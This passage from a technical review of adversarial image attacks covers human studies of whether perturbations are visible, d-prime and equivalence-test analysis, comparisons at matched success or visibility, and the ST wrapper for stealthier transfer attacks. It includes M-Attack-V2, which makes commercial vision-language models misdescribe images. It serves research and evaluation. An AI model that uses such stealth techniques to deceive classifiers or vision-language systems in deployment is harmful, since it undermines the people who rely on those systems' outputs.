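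Conspicuous attacks can also be hard to trace. PI was among the hardest to trace, yet its LPIPS of 0.303 was the fourth worst of the 24 rows. The classifier confused it with similar-looking attacks, which are also conspicuous, so low traceability may simply mean that an attack closely resembles others.

The two measures agree for generative attacks, which were both the most visible family and the easiest to trace. Their nearly constant texture may explain both results, since it stands out against smooth backgrounds and recurs from one photograph to the next. A person who saw many such images might learn to recognize the texture, but the tracing experiment measured the accuracy of a trained network, which does not show how accurate people would be.

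## Asking people whether the attack is visible

The direct way to find out whether people notice a perturbation is to show them altered images and ask. Studies of adversarial images mostly use four tasks to do this, and what the answers mean depends on the task.

| Task | What it measures | Result if nobody can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one image as original or modified | Whether the image arouses suspicion on its own | People call altered and clean images "modified" equally often |
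| Pick the altered image from a pair | Whether people can tell altered from clean | 50% correct |
| Choose the better-looking of two attacks | Which attack looks better | Mostly "similar", or an even split |
| Rate one image on a scale | How strongly people suspect the image | Altered and clean images get the same average |

Asking participants to judge a single image most closely matches how people encounter adversarial images online. But people differ in how readily they answer "modified". A participant who gives that answer only when sure will not report altered images that looked slightly odd.

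Showing images in pairs avoids this problem, since the participant has to choose one of the two. Researchers still have to decide whether a pair shows one photograph before and after the attack or two unrelated photographs. The task is much easier when both images come from the same photograph, because the participant only has to spot the difference, as *Hide and Seek* showed with Instagram-style filters.

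Asking people to choose between images from two attacks can rank the attacks, but it can't show whether people would notice either one, because the comparison includes no clean image. A rating scale separates mild suspicion from certainty, but the ratings mean little unless the same people also rate clean images.

### Flag rates need a clean-image rate

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran a small single-image study in *Latent Transfer Attack*. Their attack, LTA, uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. LTA alters the code instead of the pixels, which produces smooth, low-frequency changes.

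Eight participants saw images one at a time, in random order, and answered "original" or "modified". The images were 50 clean photographs and 50 from each of four attacks: LTA, DiffAttack, GI-FGSM (a momentum attack that initializes the momentum differently) and P2FA (a 2025 attack on internal features). Participants answered "original" for 91.5% of the clean photographs, 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.2% of GI-FGSM's, 19.0% of LTA's and 11.5% of P2FA's.

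People called DiffAttack's images original 57.0% of the time and clean images 91.5% of the time, so they often noticed something. The 57.0% is close to the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the chance level, but people who were only guessing would have called both kinds of image original equally often.

Psychologists measure such a gap with the sensitivity index d′, pronounced "d-prime". It assumes that every image arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the amounts follow one bell curve for clean images and another of the same width, further along, for altered ones. The participant answers "modified" whenever the suspicion passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is

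$$d' = z(H)-z(F),$$

where H is the share of altered images that people call modified, F is the share of clean images that they call modified, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1). A more cautious participant has a lower H and a lower F but the same d′. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart.

In this study F is 100 − 91.5 = 8.5%. Participants flagged 43.0% of DiffAttack's images and 88.5% of P2FA's, so

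$$d'_{\text{DiffAttack}} = z(0.430)-z(0.085) = -0.18+1.37 \approx 1.2,$$

$$d'_{\text{P2FA}} = z(0.885)-z(0.085) = 1.20+1.37 \approx 2.6.$$

The same model predicts that these viewers, shown an attacked image beside an unrelated clean one, would pick out the attacked image with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That probability is about 80% for DiffAttack and about 97% for P2FA. DiffAttack was much harder to spot than the other three attacks, but it was far from invisible.

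The table also lists the metrics and average success rates that Shaar and colleagues report with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The averages include the success rate on the surrogate itself.

| Images | Flagged as modified (%) | d′ | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.5 | 0 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| DiffAttack | 43.0 | 1.2 | 23.31 | 0.124 | 51.1 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8 | 2.2 | 25.86 | 0.323 | 52.2 |
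| LTA | 81.0 | 2.2 | 22.26 | 0.235 | 89.9 |
| P2FA | 88.5 | 2.6 | 26.92 | 0.232 | 83.4 |

Ranked from least to most visible, P2FA comes first and DiffAttack third by PSNR, but people ranked DiffAttack first and P2FA last. LPIPS also ranks DiffAttack first, but it places P2FA well ahead of GI-FGSM, which people found slightly harder to spot than P2FA.

These attacks also did not all have the same budget. LTA's nominal budget is 16/255, but it penalises larger changes instead of clipping them. Its PSNR converts to a root-mean-square change of about 19.7 and DiffAttack's to 17.4, both more than a strict cap of 16 allows. When Shaar and colleagues varied LTA's budget from 4 to 32, its average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, so the nominal budget hardly constrains the attack.

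The eight participants judged all four attacks against one set of clean photographs, so F is the same for each attack and the raw flag rates rank the attacks in the same order as d′. If the clean images or the participants differ between attacks, the two rankings may not match.

### The same flag rate with different clean images

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate almost identical to DiffAttack's. (This Zhao is not the Zhao of the 23-attack benchmark.) The paper's attack, M-Attack-V2, targets commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It uses openly available models to alter an image, within an L-infinity budget, so that the target describes a different scene.

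In the first test, participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. The paper stresses that participants missed the other 58% at the larger budget even though they had been told to look for perturbations. They also wrongly flagged 2% of the clean images at a budget of 16 and 6.9% at a budget of 8.

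| Study and attack | Altered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues, DiffAttack | 43.0 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget 16 | 42.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget 8 | 27.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

DiffAttack and M-Attack-V2 at a budget of 16 have similar flag rates, but M-Attack-V2 is clearly easier to spot as measured by d′. Its participants were more reluctant to flag images, flagging only 42% of the altered ones and almost none of the clean ones. With the same sensitivity and a threshold midway between the curves for clean and altered images, they would have flagged about 82% of the altered images and 18% of the clean ones.

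The d′ of 1.9 is uncertain, because z changes quickly near 0%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% it would have been 2.1, and with 4%, 1.5. Each session had only 25 clean images, so one extra false alarm raises a session's rate by four points. Averaging people's rates before computing d′ introduces another error. Suppose two viewers both have a d′ of 2, but one flags 2.3% of clean images and 50% of altered ones, while the other flags 50% and 97.7%. Their pooled rates are 26% and 74%, which give a d′ of only 1.3. Researchers should compute d′ for each person and then average. All the values in the table come from pooled rates and are probably somewhat low.

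The false-alarm rate also rose from 2% to 6.9% when the budget fell, probably because participants who found few obvious perturbations began to suspect ordinary photographs. The rate therefore depends on the particular mix of images and participants, and researchers can't reuse one from an earlier study.

### Ranking attacks without clean images

The M-Attack-V2 researchers ran a second test comparing their attack with three other attacks. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all at a budget of 16. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 32% of those from M-Attack-V2 and 30% of those from its predecessor, M-Attack.

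These four percentages average 50% by design, because every participant had to pick half the images. The average would have been 50% whether all four attacks were invisible or all four were blatant. Each attack's rate also depends on which other attacks are in the test, so adding a fifth, very conspicuous attack would have lowered the other four rates. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the 42% from the first test.

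The ranking is still informative, because people picked AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's even though SSA-CWA's average L2 change is slightly larger (0.060 against 0.057 on the 0 to 1 scale). At the bottom of the ranking, M-Attack-V2 makes a change about a fifth larger than M-Attack's, and people picked the two at nearly the same rate (32% and 30%). Zhao and colleagues infer that people can't see the difference, but the spread they report, 8 to 10 points for each attack, is too wide to support that inference. If the spread is the standard deviation between the ten participants, a true gap of up to about ten points would fit the data.

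The user study in the 23-attack benchmark also included no clean images. Zhao and colleagues chose 10 photographs and altered each with all 24 methods. For each photograph, they formed all 276 pairs of different methods and added 24 pairs of a method with itself. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples judged the 3,000 pairs, answering "left", "right" or "similar" when asked which image had the higher visual quality.

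This design measures relative quality, because the students always compared two altered images and never had to decide whether an image was altered. An attack could win most of its comparisons and still be obvious to anyone, so the finding that generative attacks looked worst doesn't establish how often a person would notice one. The 24 self-pairs are a useful check, because a student who prefers one of two identical images must be guessing.

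The study gives better evidence about families of attacks than about single attacks. It compared any two methods on only ten photographs. If each image pair got a single judgement, a split of 7 to 3 or wider would arise by chance about a third of the time. The study compared the five generative methods with the other 19 in 950 image pairs, but these all came from the same ten photographs, and some photographs hide a perturbation better than others.

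Pairwise choices can also produce a scale. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each attack a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}.$$

If A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, A's strength is 4 times B's. If B beats C in 7 of 10, B's strength is 2.33 times C's. A should then beat C with odds of 9.3 to 1, or about 90% of the time. Including the clean photograph as a competitor would give the scale a reference point, because an attack with the same strength as the clean photograph does not visibly reduce quality. Zhao and colleagues did not include the clean photograph in their pairs.

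### SCOOTER: ratings, controls and an equivalence test

The most careful protocol comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a study of unrestricted attacks, which recolour or redraw parts of an image with no cap on pixel changes. The study recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and ran one experiment for each of six attacks. In total, 346 people completed the task, 50 to 74 per attack.

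Each participant first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly. They then took a comprehension check with six pairs of unrelated photographs, where the researchers had edited one photograph in each pair by hand. They had to find the edited image in at least five pairs, which someone guessing at random would manage about 11% of the time. None of the edits came from an adversarial attack, so the check didn't teach people what to look for in the main task.

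The main task had 50 clean photographs, 50 images from one attack, and six attention checks. Three checks were grossly corrupted pictures, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Participants rated every image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more attention checks. The software drew the images at random, so a participant would seldom see both versions of a photograph.

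Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to the first experiment and kept 74. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out for other reasons. Some who failed the colour test had never used the "I don't see a digit" button, so they were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind. Screening matters more here than in most experiments, because bored participants who click at random give clean and altered images the same average score, which makes the attack look invisible.

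Even with attentive participants, an ordinary significance test that finds no difference between the ratings of clean and altered images doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small study will often miss a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues use two one-sided tests instead. They call an attack imperceptible only if the data reject both Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2 at the 5% level, where Δ is the average rating of clean images minus that of altered ones.

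Suppose a study finds a gap of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.15. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, since the gap is less than one standard error from zero. The equivalence test measures how surprising a gap this small would be if the true gap were 0.2. The observed gap is two thirds of a standard error below that limit, which gives a p-value of 0.25, so the study has not shown equivalence. With more participants and a standard error of 0.05, the same gap is two standard errors below the limit, the p-value falls to 0.02, and the study shows equivalence. (The other test, against −0.2, succeeds in both cases.) A larger sample therefore makes it easier to show that an attack is invisible with the equivalence test, whereas a smaller sample makes it easier with the ordinary test. Before running these tests, the researchers fit a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences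 in how suspicious people are and how odd the photographs look.

All six attacks failed, and none came close.

| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the ResNet-50 (%) | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Edges and background, with a diffusion model | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Redraws the whole image with a diffusion model | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
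| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Mostly background edges, with a diffusion model | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues set the margin of 0.2 using data from the first three experiments. They simulated many smaller panels from the data and based the margin on how much the average rating of clean images varied. The margin therefore reflects sampling noise, not the smallest difference that matters to a viewer. This would be a serious objection if an attack had scored near the limit, but the smallest gap is more than five times the margin.

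The clean ratings also shifted by much more than 0.2 in later experiments. People rated clean photographs at 1.03 when they were shown with NCF's garish recolouring and at 0.59 when they were shown with AdvPP's subtler changes. This is the same effect as the rise in false alarms in the M-Attack-V2 test, where hard-to-spot alterations made people doubt real photographs. SemAdv ranks ahead of ACA if only the altered images are compared, but ACA is slightly ahead when measured by the gap to the clean images. Fazlija and colleagues regard the two as about equal.

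Participants in the study by Shaar and colleagues accepted 57% of DiffAttack's images as originals, but in SCOOTER the attack's average rating fell between "probably modified" and "definitely modified". The surrogates may account for much of the difference. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which small changes rarely fool, and they suggest that fooling it takes more conspicuous changes.

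### Choices that change the result

Control photographs have to look unaltered, and many photographs in ImageNet do not. Fazlija and colleagues found watermarks, coloured frames, filters and collages. The three photographs that the model classified most confidently were all usable without cropping or replacement in only 447 of the 1,000 categories. They also rejected the image set from the 2017 contest, partly because some of its pictures already look altered. The M-Attack-V2 experiments used source images from that set. A watermark can make people flag both the clean and attacked versions of a photograph, which lowers d′ and makes the attack look stealthier than it is.

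SCOOTER's participants saw only images that had fooled the model. AdvPP succeeded on 8.1% of 2,966 photographs, or about 240, and NCF on more than 2,700, so the groups rating the two attacks saw different sets of photographs. AdvPP's successes may be the photographs that needed the least change, in which case its rating is better than it would be across all the photographs. The same problem arises with transfer attacks if researchers show only the successes. They can avoid it by showing altered versions of the same photographs for every attack, whether or not those versions fooled a model.

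**Viewing time.** Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second, whereas SCOOTER set no time limit. Its participants spent 6.8 seconds per image on average, with individual averages from 2 to 21 seconds. They spent around 18 to 19 minutes on each of the first four experiments but about 23 on AdvPP and ACA, whose images they found harder. Faster participants tended to do better, but a time limit wouldn't necessarily help, because people who found the task hard probably slowed down. Only an experiment that assigns viewing times at random can separate the effect of viewing time from that of difficulty.

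The size of the image on the screen can change how attacks rank in visibility, as well as how often people notice them overall. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels, so a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel repeats about 20 times per degree. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres and showing the image pixel for pixel, it repeats about 47 times per degree, close to the finest pattern people can see. A checkerboard of squares eight pixels wide repeats about 2.5 times per degree on the monitor and 6 times on the phone, and is easy to see on both. Small displays thus hide the fine noise of PGD and DI but leave the broad patterns of a generative attack visible. Fazlija and colleagues excluded people without a desktop computer, but their participants' screens still varied in resolution.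 A study that compares fine and coarse perturbations should fix the number of screen pixels per image pixel and report it.

People who know what adversarial noise looks like will find more of it, so Zhao and colleagues' graduate students were probably stricter judges than the public. People's answers also depend on how many altered images they expect. Four fifths of the images in Shaar and colleagues' study were altered, compared with half in SCOOTER. Outside the laboratory, very few images are altered, and people who aren't looking for perturbations will flag fewer of them than participants did in any of these studies.

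**Numbers of people and images.** Shaar and colleagues' percentages fit 400 answers per method, from eight people who each judged 50 images. On that count, GI-FGSM and LTA differ by a single answer. Treating 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for DiffAttack's 57.0%, which is too optimistic, since the answers come from only eight people and 50 photographs. Its square is closer to

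$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{person}}^2}{n_{\text{people}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n_{\text{images}}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{n_{\text{people}}\,n_{\text{images}}}.$$

If rates varied by 15 points across people and 30 across images, with 35 points of remaining variation, all plausible values, the standard error would be about 7 points. Having ten times as many people judge the same 50 photographs would reduce it only to about 4.6, because the photographs would then be the main source of error. Differences between attacks are estimated more precisely, since the same people judged every attack and a suspicious participant raises all the rates. Shaar and colleagues call their study small and its result directional.

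For each attack, SCOOTER collected 2,500 ratings of altered images and 2,500 of clean ones from 50 participants, at a cost of about £215. Fazlija and colleagues also tried using the vision-language model GPT-4o for a first pass, which could rate all 2,966 images for about $4.90. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 95% of NCF's images but to only 29% of those from AdvPP, the least visible attack, so it would have missed most of AdvPP's images.

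### Do the more visible attacks transfer better?

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether images that people find convincing transfer less widely. On four more classifiers with ordinary training, they found near-zero rank correlations between how imperceptible the attacks were to people and how widely the images transferred. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that stealthier attacks may transfer less well.

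The kinds of attack tested partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' attacks share one L-infinity cap, and using more of it can make an attack both more transferable and more visible. The unrestricted attacks in SCOOTER have no such cap. NCF can turn a wall red, and ACA can redraw the whole scene. How odd the result looks depends on whether the colour or the drawing is plausible, which may have little to do with how well it fools another classifier. All six attacks were also plainly visible on average, so SCOOTER could not test whether making an attack nearly invisible reduces its transferability.

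The evidence on each side is also weaker than the two conclusions suggest. Only some of Zhao and colleagues' metrics support the conflict, and their students' low opinion applies to only one family of attacks, the generative ones.

Fazlija and colleagues also conclude that success against the model under attack does not correlate with imperceptibility, but in their table the more successful attacks tended to look more fake. Ranking the six attacks by how often they fooled the ResNet-50 and by how fake their images looked gives a Spearman correlation of 0.83, or 0.71 if visibility is measured by the gap to the clean ratings. AdvPP fooled the model least and looked most real, while NCF fooled it most and looked most fake. With six attacks, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it does not support the claim that the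 two are unrelated. The correlation for transfer could still be near zero, because this one covers only success against the model used to craft the images.

In Shaar and colleagues' study of four attacks, the ones that were easier to spot also weren't consistently more successful. DiffAttack was the hardest to spot and had the lowest average success, as a trade-off would predict. But GI-FGSM and LTA were equally easy to spot, and GI-FGSM averaged 52.2% success to LTA's 89.9%. P2FA was the easiest to spot and less successful than LTA. LTA made larger pixel changes than GI-FGSM and exceeded the cap of 16, so a table restricted to attacks within that cap would have excluded it, even though the eight participants found its images no more suspicious than GI-FGSM's.

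## Comparing attacks at matched success or matched visibility

The eight participants in Shaar and colleagues' study found LTA's and GI-FGSM's images equally suspicious, so the difference between the two attacks' success rates is a comparison at equal visibility. That match was a coincidence, but researchers can arrange one by changing the budget, because a larger budget usually makes an attack both more successful and easier to see. Running an attack at several budgets gives a success rate and a visibility score for each budget, and the line through these points is the attack's operating curve.

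Two operating curves can be compared in two ways. In a matched-success comparison, each attack gets the budget at which it reaches a shared success rate, and the attacks are compared on visibility. In a matched-visibility comparison, each attack gets the budget at which it reaches a shared visibility score, and the attacks are compared on success rate. One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both success and visibility and better on one of them.

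### Running the sweep

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) predates the argument about visibility and advises people who build defences to plot attack success against budget. If success ever falls as the budget grows, or never reaches 100% however large the budget, the attack probably has a fault. This advice is about attacks with full knowledge of the model. A transfer attack can fail on a few images that it fooled the target with at a smaller budget, because it optimizes against the surrogate and not the target, but a sustained fall in success would still be suspicious.

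A comparison of transfer attacks adds a visibility score to that plot. The steps are:

1. Choose photographs that every target model classifies correctly, and use the same ones for every attack and budget.
2. Choose budgets that take each attack from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32.
3. Run every attack at every budget, with a step size that suits the budget.
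4. Round the results to whole colour values, then record the success rate on each target and the visibility of every image, including the ones that fail.
5. Plot success against visibility, and interpolate to a common value of one or the other.
6. Resample the photographs to find out how much the gap between the attacks could vary by chance.

The range of budgets needs to extend well below 16/255. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift in recent work from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks. If a strong attack succeeds on 95% of images at 16/255 and a weak one on 30%, their success rates will overlap only if the strong attack has a much smaller budget or the weak one a much larger one.

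The step size has to change with the budget. With the usual ten steps of 1.6, raising the cap from 16 to 32 would leave the images unchanged, and the curve would go flat only because the steps were too small to use the extra budget. With a cap of 2, the same steps overshoot on the second update. A common remedy is to keep the step at one tenth of the budget. Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of iterations to check that success has stopped rising. Because momentum attacks can get worse with more iterations, Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer success against iterations and using the plot to choose the number.

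Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest budget that fools the model on each image instead of running a whole grid of budgets. The success rate at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest budget is no larger. This shortcut works less well for transfer attacks because it assumes that an image that fools the target at a budget of 8 will also fool it at 10, which a transfer attack doesn't guarantee. The search also requires the target's outputs, so a real transfer attacker couldn't choose budgets that way. Using one budget for all images is closer to the attacker's situation.

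For a common success rate s\*, the researcher finds the two neighbouring budgets whose success rates S₁ and S₂ lie on either side of it. If V₁ and V₂ are the visibility scores at those budgets, the interpolated visibility is

$$V^*=V_1+\frac{s^*-S_1}{S_2-S_1}\,(V_2-V_1).$$

Swapping S and V gives the success rate at a common visibility score.

### An invented example

The figures below are made up to show the calculation. Attack A pushes most colour values to the limit, and attack B does not.

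| Budget (out of 255) | A: success (%) | A: LPIPS | B: success (%) | B: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.10 | 41 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 62 | 0.19 | 58 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 74 | 0.29 | 70 | 0.16 |

Attack A succeeds more often than attack B at every budget, so an ordinary table of success rates at 16/255 would list A first, with 74% to B's 70%. But B is less visible at that budget, so neither attack is better on both measures.

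Interpolating linearly between A's results (45% success at an LPIPS of 0.10 and 62% at 0.19) gives A a success rate of about 56% at B's LPIPS of 0.16. B's success rate is 70%, so the ranking reverses and B leads by 14 points. B also comes out ahead when success is matched at 70%, because A's LPIPS is then about 0.26, compared with 0.16 for B.

To estimate a 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap, the researcher draws 1,000 photographs at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 in the test set and recomputes both curves and the gap. The researcher repeats this about 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Each draw has to use the same photographs for both attacks at every budget, because some photographs are easy for any attack, so the two success rates rise and fall together from draw to draw. If exactly one of the two attacks succeeds on a quarter of the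 photographs, the gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Treating the two rates as separate samples would give about 2.1 points.

Resampling photographs doesn't measure how much the results depend on the choice of target models. Seven targets are a small sample of the classifiers an attacker might meet, and an attack can do better than another on five and worse on two. The simplest safeguard is to report results for each target separately.

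### Why success against budget is not enough

*Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) plots success against budget for budgets from 2 to 32, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) plots success against budget for several families of transfer attack. The curves for most methods in *BlackboxBench* are roughly parallel, which suggests that a stronger attack's advantage is equivalent to a fairly constant amount of extra budget.

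*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measures that advantage. Its method, LI-Boost, favours perturbations that vary little between neighbouring pixels. The researchers ran MI-FGSM with and without LI-Boost at budgets from 4/255 to 14/255. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the boosted version beat plain MI-FGSM at the next budget up, so they describe the gain as equivalent to an extra 2/255 of budget. They take this as evidence that LI-Boost uses its budget better and doesn't just perturb more.

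That is a fair reading of the success rates, but the saving it describes is in the norm cap. LI-Boost also makes the perturbation smoother, which can make it easier to see at the same cap. An LI-Boost image at 8/255 could therefore be more or less visible than an MI-FGSM image at 10/255, and telling which would require a visibility score for each point.

Two attacks can be compared at matched visibility even when one of them has no budget to vary. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) compares a competition entry, which alters an image's compressed code, with an unnamed "traditional" attack run at three budgets. The surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the target is a DenseNet-121.

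| Attack | Budget | Success (%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 4/255 | 5.23 | 0.8627 |
| Traditional | 8/255 | 15.35 | 0.7876 |
| Traditional | 16/255 | 43.38 | 0.6032 |
| Competition entry | None | 100 | 0.7814 |

Interpolating to an SSIM of 0.7814 gives the traditional attack a success rate of about 16%, against 100% for the competition entry. But the baseline is weak. Zhao and colleagues measured 79.6% for plain PGD at 16/255 with the same surrogate and target architectures, almost twice the 43.4% here. The image sets and settings may differ, but a matched comparison can exaggerate a new attack's advantage as easily as a fixed-budget one if the baseline is poorly run.

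Matching attacks on success rate is unreliable when success barely changes with the perturbation budget. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, raising the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 kept the success rate between 75.5% and 79.0% on unseen convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on unseen vision transformers. With 1,000 test images, chance alone could move a 77% success rate by about 2.6 points either way, which covers nearly the whole range for the convolutional networks. Almost any budget could therefore count as a match.

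The study takes the flat curves as evidence that success and perturbation size measure different things. Carlini and colleagues' checks suggest two more ordinary explanations to rule out first. The models might misread many of the clean scans, in which case much of the success would occur without any attack, or the code might not be applying the budget correctly. Running the sweep with a budget of zero would test the first possibility. If the curves really are flat, the sensible comparison uses the smallest budget, since larger budgets make the perturbation more visible without increasing success.

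### Dai and colleagues' argument

*AdvAD* (2025) includes an early plot of transfer success against visibility. AdvAD is an attack modelled on diffusion, and running it with more steps makes the change less visible but less transferable. Among the attacks plotted, the more successful ones were clearly more visible, but AdvAD did better on both measures at comparable levels. The researchers suggest that the best compromise is the point where AdvAD's success curve crosses its visibility curve. That point means little, because the two curves have different units and rescaling either one would move it.

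Dai and colleagues go further in their 2026 preprint, arguing that transfer and imperceptibility appear to conflict only because attacks are compared at one budget. They argue that stronger attacks already produce less visible perturbations when success rates match. To test this, they varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten iterations, and plotted success against eight visibility metrics.

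The table gives their results at 16/255. GRA uses further gradient information to adjust the direction of each update. MEF averages gradients over sampled points near the current perturbation, and MDCSMEF adds a step size that shrinks for individual colour values. OPS also samples a neighbourhood. The third column is an estimate that excludes the surrogate, for reasons explained below.

| Attack | Reported success (%) | Estimated success on the seven unseen models (%) | LPIPS |
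|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0 | 22.3 | 0.155 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9 | 34.7 | 0.289 |
| DIM | 57.1 | 50.9 | 0.296 |
| GRA | 74.7 | 71.1 | 0.262 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2 | 78.5 | 0.214 |
| OPS | 96.1 | 95.5 | 0.293 |

PGD is the least visible attack in the table, but it succeeds on only 32% of attempts. According to their plots, the stronger attacks reach 32% at much smaller budgets, where they also score better than PGD on the reported metrics. They conclude that PGD's apparent advantage comes from the shared budget.

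The published numbers allow a partial check without reading values off the plots. MDCSMEF reaches 50.1% success at a budget of 6/255, so it presumably needs no more than that to reach PGD's 32%. At that budget its root-mean-square change is at most 6, while PGD's PSNR at 16/255 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 9.5. MDCSMEF must therefore have a better PSNR than PGD at matched success. MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22/255 to reach 49.8%, almost four times as much as MDCSMEF. Its step size must have grown with the budget, since ten steps of 1.6 would have given the same images at 22 as at 16.

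The sampling attacks' savings require extra computation that neither axis of the plot shows. Averaging over a neighbourhood takes many gradient computations for each update, so attacks matched on success can still differ in computing time.

The fixed-budget figures also show less of a trade-off than the team suggests. They write that the stronger the attack, the worse its imperceptibility, but LPIPS shows no such trend among the attacks stronger than PGD. At the same budget, MDCSMEF succeeds more often than MI-FGSM, DIM and GRA and has a lower LPIPS than all three. FID does rise with each stronger attack, from 40.9 for PGD to 143.2 for OPS, but Inception v3 is one of the seven targets, so FID partly measures transfer here too.

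### How the ST wrapper works

Having argued that strong attacks have an unused advantage in visibility, Dai and colleagues built a method to increase it. They call it ST, for stealthy transfer attack. It keeps an existing attack's way of choosing a direction and changes how the perturbation then moves. The starting point is a penalty on the largest change to any colour value:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -J(\delta)+\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

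Here δ is the perturbation, J is the surrogate's loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The altered image must also stay within the valid colour range. The penalty is awkward to optimize directly because it depends only on whichever values happen to be largest. A standard identity rewrites it with a second set of numbers, the dual variable z, which has one entry per colour value:

$$\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{\|z\|_1\le\lambda}\langle\delta,z\rangle .$$

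The right-hand side multiplies each change by its entry in z and adds up the products, where the absolute values of the entries in z can total at most λ. If the changes are 16, 3 and −5 and λ is 2, the sum is largest when z is 2 for the first change and 0 for the others. This gives 2 × 16 = 32, which is λ times the largest change.

ST runs two updates in each iteration, using a working copy v of the dual variable:

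$$\delta'=P_{\epsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha u-\alpha v\big),\qquad v'=P_{\lambda}\big(v+\beta(2\delta'-\delta)\big).$$

The first update moves the perturbation in the base attack's direction u, pulls it back by v, and clips it to the budget. The second adds to v wherever the perturbation has moved away from zero, then shrinks v until its absolute values total no more than λ. The shrinking subtracts the same amount from every entry, stopping at zero, so with λ = 3, (3, 1, 0.5) becomes (2.5, 0.5, 0). The pull back towards the original is therefore strongest for colour values that have moved far and stayed there.

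The largest change still reaches the budget in most of the team's results, with or without ST, so the penalty does not reduce the quantity it nominally penalizes. The team suggests, as a plausible explanation, that it reduces the number of saturated values instead, and the PSNR figures are consistent with this. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, PSNR rises from 26.92 to 29.48 dB, so the root-mean-square change falls by about a quarter, from 11.5 to 8.6.

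The update as written also steps by MI-FGSM's running total of gradients, whereas MI-FGSM steps by the sign of that total. Without the sign function, a value with a weak gradient moves less, which could reduce saturation even with no penalty. The team varied the penalty strength (λ divided by the number of colour values) from 0.1 to 5.0 and found that visibility improved as the strength rose from small to moderate values, so the penalty does contribute. A run with the strength at zero would separate the two effects.

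At 16/255, ST lowered LPIPS by 17% on average over seven base attacks. The reduction was 31% for MI-FGSM, 26% for DIM, 12% for OPS and 7% for MDCSMEF. Success rose slightly for six of the seven and fell by 0.4 points for OPS. For MI-FGSM, ST also lowered LPIPS at matched success across the sweep, and the budget needed to reach 50% success fell from 22/255 to 20/255. MDCSMEF needed 6/255 with or without ST.

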